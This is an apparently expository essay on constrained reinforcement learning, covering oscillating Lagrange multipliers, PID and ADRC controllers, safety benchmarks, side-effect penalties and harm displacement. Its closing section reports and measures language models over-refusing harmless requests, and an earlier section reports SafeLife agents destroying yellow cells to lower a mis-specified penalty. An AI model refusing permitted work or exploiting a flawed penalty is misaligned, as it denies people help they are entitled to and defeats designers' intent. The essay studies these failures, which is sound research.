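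The idea of treating the multiplier this way comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They pointed out that the usual update, which adds up past violations, is what engineers call *integral control*. Its characteristic fault is a lag of a quarter cycle, or 90 degrees, between the violation and the response, and they found this lag in the training curves of a simulated robot. Their remedy was a standard industrial controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms (PID):

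$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. The integral term is still needed, because a penalty based only on the current violation disappears when the violation does. In the speed example, K(x − d) has to equal 1 to hold the robot back, so without the integral term the robot would settle at d + 1/K, permanently over the limit.

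Some damping can occur without K. If extra speed brings diminishing returns, so that the reward is x − cx²/2, the curvature c has the same effect. Stooke and colleagues credit Platt and Barr (1988) with the general result that the curvature of the objective and the constraint together determines the damping. When training updates x and λ simultaneously in discrete steps, however, the swings die out only if the step size η is smaller than c.

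Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross an arena with hazards. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, integral control alone made the safety cost oscillate around each of four limits between 50 and 200. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot. On four tasks with different robots, proportional-integral (PI) control reduced the total violation over training across a wide range of K_I values.

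They could also shrink the swings by raising K_I alone. In the speed example, quadrupling K_I also halves both the swing in speed and the length of the cycle, if the multiplier starts the same distance from its right value. At high K_I, however, the penalty jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later set of tasks, warns in its tuning notes that a high learning rate for the multiplier instead causes excessive oscillation. Both can be right, because in the speed example a higher K_I makes the first swing smaller but, with simultaneous steps, also makes the swings grow faster. Each step now multiplies their squared size by 1 + η²K_I.

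### Later tests of PID control

Sootla and colleagues had trouble reproducing the benefit. On the tasks they used for Sauté, they found no significant difference between PID and a plain Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. In Car Goal, PID lowered the mean cost by 18%, to 13.72, but raised the 99th percentile by 30%, to 83.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger comparison, with eight tasks, two limits per task and ten runs per setting. In 7 of the 16 settings, the plain update earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit on average. A PI controller did so in 6 settings, and a fixed multiplier chosen from a sweep of 25 values did so in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining setting. At the stricter limit, the PI controller exceeded the limit in 5 of the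 8 tasks and the plain update in 1.

This result is weaker evidence against PI control than it looks. Spoor and colleagues tried only one pair of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. When the two are equal, the proportional term only doubles the weight on the latest violation. In the speed example, gains of that size would shrink the swings by about 3% per cycle. The four-legged robot's swings faded when K_P was 100 times K_I. The plain update also used a step size of 0.035, far larger than the controller's K_I, so the comparison doesn't isolate the proportional term's effect. It does show that switching to a controller with common default settings doesn't guarantee meeting a strict limit.

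Runs with a fixed multiplier exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings, even though a fixed multiplier cannot oscillate. Violations therefore result partly from training noise and from how sharply the policy changes with the penalty.

### Tightening the limit gradually

Lowering the limit gradually should cause smaller swings than cutting it suddenly. In the speed example, lowering d steadily from 1.5 to 1 over 10 units of training time keeps the swings below about 0.1 instead of 0.5. The penalty needs to be only slightly above 1 for the robot to slow down at the same rate as the limit falls.

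Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this into their controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) uses recent measurements to estimate the combined effect of everything the controller does not model, and offsets it. They also replace the limit d with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. They prove that, under conditions on its gains, the controller estimates disturbances more accurately and with less lag than integral control.

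The largest reported reduction in violations, 74%, matches the best setting in a tuning test with a simulated racecar, where the share of training spent over the limit fell from 79% with PID to 20%. In the main comparison, across four learning algorithms and two tasks, the reduction relative to PID ranged from 3% to 42%.

The gradual target seems to account for much of the gain. In the racecar task with one of the algorithms, the full method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, and removing the gradual target raised this to 65%. However, it deliberately lets the agent exceed the final limit early on, which is easier to accept in a simulator than on a street.

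*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out a related problem with very tight limits. An agent that starts out unsafe has large violations at first, so the running sum in the integral term climbs quickly and the penalty stays high long after the agent has become safe. To fix this, the paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives old violations less and less weight. In the speed example, however, this fix makes the robot settle above the limit, because once the old violations have faded from the average, only a continuing violation can keep the penalty at 1.

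### Swings that spread between states

Oscillation is harder to control when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state, as in the state-wise method of Zhang and colleagues. They describe two ways the network makes it worse. When the penalty overshoots in a dangerous state, the network generalizes and also raises the penalty in nearby safe states. And when the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network has fewer examples of it to train on and may lose the penalty that kept the agent away.

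A robot trained like this might overshoot near a school gate and then crawl along the next three streets, blocking people in places where it was never dangerous. A single multiplier for the whole town would not produce that pattern.

Their remedy adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately and damps the swings much as K does in the speed example. It also computes a target value for each multiplier and trains the network to match it, because a gradient step on the network's parameters can change the multipliers in unintended ways. On eight simulated tasks, the method was steadier than an ordinary multiplier network. When they kept the squared penalty but went back to gradient steps, training oscillated more. A PID controller also made training steadier in these tests, but it often lowered reward. Their proof that the multipliers converge assumes a network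 that can represent any function exactly, and rewards and costs that are well-behaved functions of the policy, which deep networks do not guarantee.

### Violations that cancel

Many theoretical guarantees for these methods don't rule out swings, because they cover only averages over training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an algorithm that is unsafe in every other episode. Suppose the limit is 1 and the constrained quantity alternates between 1.5 and 0.5. After 1,000 episodes the violations add up to zero, because each excess of 0.5 cancels a shortfall of 0.5, but the excesses alone total 250.

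Müller and colleagues call these two ways of counting *weak* and *strong* regret. Under a typical guarantee, weak regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation tends to zero. The alternating algorithm satisfies this. A similar guarantee for strong regret would rule out this algorithm, because large violations would have to become rare.

The usual guarantee holds for a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for an episode. Designers usually deploy the last policy instead, which could come from any point in the cycle. Even the mixture would cause extra unlisted harm. A robot that picks its speed at random from the cycle in the table causes 1.125 units of damage on average.

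Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose last policy converges to the solution. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved this for two methods that update the policy and multiplier at the same pace. One of them adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a small pull on the multiplier towards zero. The pull can be tried out in the speed example by changing the multiplier's rule to

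$$\lambda' = x - d - \tau\lambda,$$

with a small positive τ. The swings now die out, but the robot settles at a speed of d + τ, just over the limit. Aiming for d − τ corrects this. Ding and colleagues use the same kind of safety margin to show that the last policy can meet the constraint with no violation at all.

Their other method is *optimistic*, meaning that each update uses a prediction of the next gradient. It converges faster, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, though the factor depends on the problem.

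Ding and colleagues analyzed a single constraint and wrote that the extension to several was straightforward. Müller and colleagues disagreed and supplied a proof for any number of constraints. They also built an algorithm for an agent that must learn how its environment works as it acts, and showed that its strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This was the first such result for an efficient method of this type. It does not extend to large neural networks, because it covers only tasks with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, in which some policy stays strictly within every limit.

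Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply the optimistic approach to language models. They first show why the standard method can fail, using essentially the same calculation as the growing circle in the speed example. They then prove that optimistic updates converge to the solution if the policy can assign any probability to each answer. For an actual network, the last policy ends up within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the errors in each update.

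The paper's warning about the standard method needs some qualification because the calculation leaves out the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version. That penalty adds curvature, which damps the swings if the steps are small enough. The standard method fails to converge in the paper's worked example, which has one prompt and two possible answers, but the penalty there is weak (0.05) and the steps are large (0.6).

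They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful within a harmlessness limit, using step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. This shows that it tolerates large step sizes, but not how often language models oscillate at ordinary ones. In these runs, the multiplier's update used twice the current gradient minus the previous one. That is algebraically a PI controller with equal gains, applied to the logarithm of λ, so the two lines of research have arrived at nearly the same rule.

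### Several multipliers at once

With several constraints, the multipliers also compete. Roy and colleagues, who trained video-game characters under as many as five constraints, make the competition explicit by forcing all the weights to add up to one:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training raises z_k while constraint k is over budget. The reward gets the remaining weight, and a₀ is a constant. If there are three constraints, and a₀ and every z are zero, the reward and the three constraints each get 25% of the weight. If the z for collisions rises to 3, collisions get 87%, and the reward and the other two constraints get about 4% each.

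The weights on the reward and the other harms have all shrunk by the same factor, so those harms count for as much as before relative to the reward but much less relative to collisions. A policy that avoids collisions by causing some other harm therefore becomes more attractive. Ordinary multipliers have the same effect on these ratios, but it is easier to see when the weights add up to one.

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot with three policies limit both collisions and damage, and the multiplier for collisions has reached 2 while the one for damage is only 0.2. Driving fast on the pavement is then worth 10 − 8 = 2 points, crossing the gardens 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, and driving slowly 4, so the robot crosses the gardens and breaks fences. If that puts damage over its limit, the multiplier for damage rises, and once it passes 0.4 the robot switches to driving slowly. Without a limit on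 damage, there is no second multiplier, and the robot keeps crossing the gardens.

The weights add up to one so that no single multiplier can wreck training. Roy and colleagues gave a character an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty grew without bound and performance collapsed, but training stayed stable when the weights added up to one. Designers who tighten a limit beyond what any policy can achieve would create the same situation by accident.

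Because the total is bounded, the constraints can also leave the reward with too little weight for the character to learn the task. With five constraints, a₀ at zero and every z at 3, the reward would get only about 1% of the weight. Roy and colleagues found that their character could reach its goal while satisfying any one of five requirements, but when all five applied, it learned to satisfy them and failed at the task entirely. They then added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the character learned to meet all six. It learned fastest when the reward's weight could rise with the new requirement's multiplier.

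A policy that met every limit and did the task existed all along, so the training process caused the character's earlier failure. Conflicting gradients can trap an agent in a similar way.

The earlier search over fixed weights also shows how much the balance between penalties matters. With two requirements, only two combinations worked. One penalized lava 20 times as heavily as looking away from a marker, and the other penalized it 4 times as heavily.

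### Temporary shifts and shifts in the best policy

An unlisted harm can thus rise after a limit tightens for two reasons. The best policy within the new limit may cause more of the harm, as when the robot starts crossing gardens, or training may be passing through policies that nobody would choose under either limit. Better control of the multiplier can fix the second problem but not the first, because even a perfectly steady multiplier leads to the same best policy.

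To tell them apart, an experimenter can keep training until the multipliers settle and check whether the harm persists. Comparing only one checkpoint per budget can mislead. In the speed example with swings of 0.5, a run with a limit of 1.5 may stop at a speed of 1, while a run with a limit of 1 may stop at 1.5. The tighter limit would then appear to increase collisions, and the displacement ratio would have the wrong sign.

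Real runs vary about as much. On one of the running tasks Spoor and colleagues used, with a cost limit of 25, the PI controller's cost averaged 16.76 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28.28. They averaged the cost over the last 5% of each run, which removes fast swings but may leave slow ones.

Even repeated training runs can miss the best policies. When Spoor and colleagues plotted reward against cost for a hopping robot, the curve was steep at low costs, flatter in the middle and steep again at high costs. Paternain and colleagues proved that the curve for the best achievable policies cannot get steeper as the cost budget grows, so either training must have fallen short somewhere or noise must have distorted the curve.

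Temporary swings can also cause a lasting shift if designers respond by tightening the limit. Individual runs often break a limit that the average meets, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they want. Suppose the three-policy robot's designers want at most 2.5 collisions per shift, see the number swing by 1.5, and set the limit to 1 to be safe. If training later settles down, the robot will cross the gardens on every shift instead of half of them, and the damage will double from 2.5 to 5.

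## What simulated agents do to harms outside the cost function

To find out whether a tighter limit increases a harm outside the cost function, either permanently or just during training, researchers have to record that harm, and few standard experiments do. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms on two numbers, the final policy's reward and cost.

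### What the benchmarks record

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box in an arena with things to avoid. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) lists five kinds: dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Whoever sets up a task chooses which kinds carry a constraint. At every step, the software outputs a cost for each constrained kind and one combined cost, but no cost for unconstrained kinds.

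Two of the standard tasks contain a harm that the cost function leaves out. In the first constrained level of the Goal task, the robot can hit a vase without penalty, and in the same level of the Push task it can hit a pillar without penalty. A robot that swerves around dangerous areas might well hit the vase more often. But Ray and colleagues measured reward, total cost and the average cost per step over training, and none of these includes hitting the vase. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, kept this arrangement. The code in its *Task Example* explicitly leaves the vase out of the cost, and the result tables in *Safety-Gymnasium* give one reward and one cost per task.

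Ray and colleagues also trained their agents on a single number that equals 1 whenever the robot does anything unsafe. A shift from entering dangerous areas to hitting gremlins could therefore go unnoticed, like the earlier robot's switch from scrapes to injuries.

The newest of these suites, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs on graphics processors, which makes training much faster. *CRAX* tested seven safe-learning algorithms on eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and again reported reward and cost. It also trained a Lagrangian agent with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Cutting the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained, as the concave curve of Paternain and colleagues predicts. Testing for displacement would also require measuring something outside the cost. A good candidate is the block in the Push task, which can pass through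 hazards freely, although the robot pushing it incurs a cost for touching one.

None of these suites can show displacement, because an agent that met every limit by smashing the vase would score the same as one that met them and left the vase alone.

Ray and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around" because designers can get the costs wrong. They reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule against hitting people is useful whatever the robot's task. Both points are reasons to expect better lists of costs, but neither addresses what happens to a harm still missing from the list.

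Testing for that in Safety Gym would take little extra programming. An experimenter could mark the vases as constrained, so that the software outputs their cost, and then train the agent on the cost of the dangerous areas alone.

### Agents that stop doing their task

Even with such a record, some results would be misleading, because constrained agents sometimes stop doing the task. The table shows two cases with a cost limit of 25. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty with a learned multiplier.

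| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot reaching goals (Safety-Gymnasium) | PPO | 42.04 | 123.30 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Six-legged robot walking with four feet raised (CRAX) | PPO | 15.6 | 135.9 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The other constrained algorithms did little better. On the first task, none of the eight earned more than 0.28. On the second, five of the seven earned 0.1 or less, and the other two earned about 17 but exceeded the limit more than fourfold.

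A limit of 25 doesn't require this much caution. If the four-legged robot followed the PPO policy in one episode out of five and stood still in the rest, its average cost would be just under 25 and it would earn about 8.4 points, 140 times as much as the PPO-Lagrangian agent. Training therefore failed to find anything close to the best policy. Tomilin and colleagues found that starting from an unconstrained policy sometimes helps. On a task where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, agents trained this way used more of their budget and earned more than agents trained directly on the hardest level, which left much of it unused. On a task with a robot arm, however, the same method made most algorithms break the limit.

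Vase contacts were not logged in the first task, but they would probably have fallen along with the cost, giving a negative displacement ratio. That would be a poor reason to think that tighter limits protect vases, because the robot had also stopped reaching its goals, and a robot that stands still breaks no vases. Standing still also does not prevent harms of neglect, such as leaving someone to drown.

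### SafeLife and the yellow cells

Some older experiments did measure harms that the reward left out. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent earns points for creating patterns in blue squares or removing red patterns, then leaves through an exit. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them on its way. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

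To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let each level run for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished, then compared the result with a run in which the agent had never acted. The score is roughly how much green or yellow someone would have to move, add or remove to turn one outcome into the other. They used this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

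For training, they used a cruder penalty. The agent lost λ points for every cell that differed from its state at the start, and got them back if it restored the cell. (Here λ is a fixed weight that the experimenters chose.) These are the results for removing red patterns on levels with spawners, as shares of the maximum possible:

| Penalty λ | Task completed | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|
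| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation produces a yellow score of about 0.1 even without interference. So the agent with no penalty left the yellow patterns alone, while the agent with a penalty of 0.5 destroyed nearly all of them and completed almost as much of its task. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that every new yellow cell counts as a change from the starting state, which gives the penalized agent a reason to destroy it.

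The stricter penalty clearly increased a harm here. Yellow damage rose by 0.82 while green damage fell by 0.05, a displacement ratio of about 16. That ratio is unreliable because the fall was so small and the experimenters seem to have trained only one agent per setting. The rise in yellow damage is harder to dismiss because it is much larger.

The case differs from the standard definition of displacement in two ways. First, the experimenters raised a penalty weight instead of lowering a budget. Second, the penalty applied to yellow cells but compared them with the wrong baseline. It counted natural growth as damage, so an agent could reduce the penalized quantity by doing more of the harm people would object to.

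Yellow damage rises and then falls, as the three-policy robot's fence damage did, but for a different reason. A heavier penalty gives the agent even more reason to clear yellow cells, so the best policy at 1.5 should still clear them. The agent was probably doing nothing because training had failed. Wainwright and Eckersley say that in levels with spawners, random variation in the penalty is large enough to obscure the reward.

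Results on the other tasks were mixed. On levels without spawners, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced both green damage and task completion. When the agent had to remove patterns, damage fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and completion from 0.76 to 0.53. When it had to create them, damage fell from 0.35 to 0.13 and completion from 0.48 to 0.27. When the agent had to create patterns near spawners, yellow damage stayed at about 0.1 up to λ = 1. It reached 0.27 at λ = 1.5, where the agent completed only 3% of its task. In a navigation task, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 7% without reducing green damage.

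Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* later tested many more penalty values. The exact penalty made little difference to pattern removal until it reached about 0.35. Beyond that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects approached zero only after the agent had stopped doing its task. No intermediate value gave a good compromise between performance and side effects. In pattern creation, every agent got a lower combined score for reward, speed and side effects than an agent that did nothing.

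### Penalizing changes in what the agent could do

Counting changed cells treats a crate moved one square as no better than a pattern destroyed forever. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) instead penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife with the reward

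$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,P(s,a), \qquad P(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr|.$$

R is the ordinary task reward, and P is a penalty, weighted by λ and averaged over n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward the agent can expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent loses points for any action that makes an auxiliary goal easier or harder to achieve than doing nothing would.

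The penalty is small for anything the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in at most k steps each way, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 per step differs between those states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor of γ = 0.97, the difference is at most 1 when each direction takes one step, but could be as large as 33 when the change is irreversible.

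In the main tests, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large, which had nothing to do with green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty. The table compares the results with those of PPO, which had no penalty.

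| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Green damage relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

A penalty defined without reference to green cells thus protected them on all four tasks, though not equally well. It worked best on the one task Turner and colleagues had used to tune their settings. They also tested the agents on their training levels. When they used new levels in every episode, AUP still did less damage than PPO.

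Agents trained with a version of the changed-cell penalty protected green cells better than AUP agents when removing patterns and when creating them among many green cells, but they earned less reward. Near spawners, they usually earned none.

Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP works because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so protecting one goal protects others. In the terms used for the three-policy robot, the harms are complements. This reasoning should fail for harms that leave the agent's own options unchanged. For example, a delivery robot that frightens a child can still do everything it could do before. Turner and colleagues mention the related problem that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary goals.

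Their tests also can't show whether AUP moved harm elsewhere, because they scored only green cells. In the spawner task, this excluded the yellow cells, where the earlier penalty had caused damage.

AUP can also make an agent too cautious. With a final λ of 0.1, the AUP agent earned 98% of PPO's reward on the easiest task and did just over half as much damage. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Wainwright and Eckersley expected any protection against side effects to reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of the best policies but not of the ones that training finds. On two tasks, AUP earned more reward than PPO while doing less damage.

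### How to test for displacement

A test has to start by measuring the cost of an unconstrained agent, because only limits below that cost force the agent to change. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO already stays within the limit of 25, so lowering a looser limit to 25 should change nothing. On the easiest Point Goal level, its cost is about 100. Testing only limits of 15, 25 and 35 would miss what happens as the limit falls from 100 to 35, including the first switch to a different policy.

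The unlisted harms must not influence training or the choice of settings, since an experimenter who picks the settings with the least vase damage has in effect added vases to the objective. It helps to record several unlisted harms, including some that the agent might cause by avoiding the listed harm and some that should fall along with it. The block in CRAX's Push task is an interesting case because a robot that avoids hazards may steer the block around them too, or it may stay outside them and push the block straight through.

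Comparing agents that do the same amount of work is harder, because a binding limit lowers reward by definition. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned an average of 24% of PPO's reward. Suppose a tighter limit cuts a robot's deliveries from 10 to 5 per shift and its pavement blockages from 4 to 3. Blockages per delivery have risen from 0.4 to 0.6, and a second robot making the missing deliveries in the same way would bring the total to 6. Reporting both total blockages and blockages per delivery shows whether an agent has become more careful or is just doing less.

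Reward can also change for reasons unrelated to the cost limit. On the easiest level of CRAX's Push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that controls how far the policy can move in each update. The Lagrangian agent's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed at about 25. Someone who tuned the agent at one limit but not at the other could mistake a difference like this for an effect of tightening the limit.

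Each budget needs several training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on the easiest level of each task and calculated how uncertain the average would be with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. If a harm outside the cost function varied as much, five runs at each of two budgets would leave a margin of about ±31% on the difference, so a 25% rise could easily be chance. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely and gave a narrower interval than all 20.

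Until recently, this many runs would have taken a lot of computing time. In CRAX, a full PPO run on the robot-arm task takes 13 minutes on one processor, so ten runs at each of six budgets would take 13 hours.

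## What a stricter harmlessness limit does to helpfulness

Few robot experiments measure a harm outside the cost function. Researchers who train language models to avoid harmful answers do so more often, because they also count how many harmless requests the models refuse. Most of these studies change the training data instead of lowering a budget, but they provide the most evidence about what happens when a limit on harm gets stricter.

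### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers often teach a chatbot to be helpful by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly on it. A single preference works badly for dangerous requests, because the rater has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

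*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had raters rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, and the labels pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

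Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, which lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. A learned multiplier sets the penalty.

They ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and from the second round on they attacked the model to find new prompts that produced harmful answers. The share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of the model's helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which implies it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original model.

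Harm fell and helpfulness rose, but this doesn't show that a stricter limit makes a model more helpful. Alpaca had plenty of room to improve on both, and every round trained it further on both. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights in place of the learned multiplier. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the learned multiplier did.

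### A limit with a statistical guarantee

A model can meet its limit on the training prompts and miss it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this in two steps. During training, they replace the limit on average cost with a more pessimistic one,

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau,$$

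where τ is the budget and K grows when the designers want more confidence or have fewer samples. They then test the trained model on prompts they had set aside, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the budget, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is then at most δ, which the designers choose. The guarantee assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that the average cost in the test is roughly normally distributed. It also applies only to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses.

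With δ at 0.1 and a budget of zero, none of 30 training runs returned a model that broke the limit. A method with a 10% failure rate would have only about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the high-confidence model more helpful than a Safe RLHF model in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. On harmlessness, it rated the high-confidence model better in 46% of cases and worse in 29%.

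Chittepu and colleagues then tightened the constraint by cutting the budget from 0 to −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the limit down to −7 but missed it at −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five limits. They trained each method once per budget and reported only whether it met the limit. To look for displacement, they would also have needed to report how helpful each model was and how many harmless requests it refused. Such sweeps may take less compute with the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights.

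### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A refusal is almost always safe, so a model can easily lower its average harm score by refusing more often. But some harmless requests look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Refusing such requests is called *over-refusal*.

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests are normally distributed around 0 and those of harmful requests around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1.

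| Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 adds 1.6 wrong refusals for every harmful answer it prevents. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 4.3. A stricter limit trades harmful answers for wrong refusals, but better training can reduce both. If the model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart better, so that harmful ones score around 3, a threshold of 1.5 reduces both error rates to 6.7%.

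Training a model only on refusals can make it much less likely to give unsafe answers but much more likely to refuse safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of refusing requests for political manipulation, but wanted it to still answer factual questions about politics. Its refusal rate on manipulative requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, rose from 2% to 74%.

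Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the training mix more gradually in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They trained a small Portuguese model six times with the same 1,539 examples of refusals and 280 of helpful answers, raising the share of general data from 10% to 60%. With 10%, the model handled all 16 harmful test requests safely but refused 11 of 34 harmless ones. With 50%, it refused only 2 harmless requests but failed on 2 harmful ones. With 60%, it refused 4 harmless requests and failed on 1 harmful one. Differences of one or two answers could easily be chance, especially with one training run per mix, but the drop from 11 wrong refusals to 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

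Comparing different companies' models gives another impression. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. These are five of the models, on a benchmark of requests that look more dangerous than they are:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
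|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Tightening a given model's limit may still make it less helpful, despite the lack of correlation across models. Models differ both in where they set the threshold and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Airavata does badly on both measures, which suggests that it distinguishes requests poorly, and Qwen does well on both. Differences like these can hide a trade-off within each model.

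### Lost helpfulness and unlisted harm

Whether over-refusal counts as displacement depends on the reward. In Safe RLHF, the reward model should give an unhelpful refusal a low score. If the training prompts include harmless requests, the chatbot loses reward when it refuses them, so these refusals are part of the known tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness rather than displacement.

López-Ávila and colleagues' refusal-only training had no such reward and no harmless requests. Wrong refusals were an unlisted harm because nothing in the objective counted them. They rose by 72 percentage points, while unsafe answers fell by 26. That would give a displacement ratio of about 2.8, although the two rates come from different sets of prompts and the experimenters added training data instead of cutting a budget.

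Even a reward that counts refusals may miss much of the harm they do. An early version of the Portuguese model refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis. A helpfulness score might penalize those refusals no more than a refusal to write a limerick. Menezes and colleagues reduced the problem by adding more examples of such requests to the training data, which in effect made training account for this harm.

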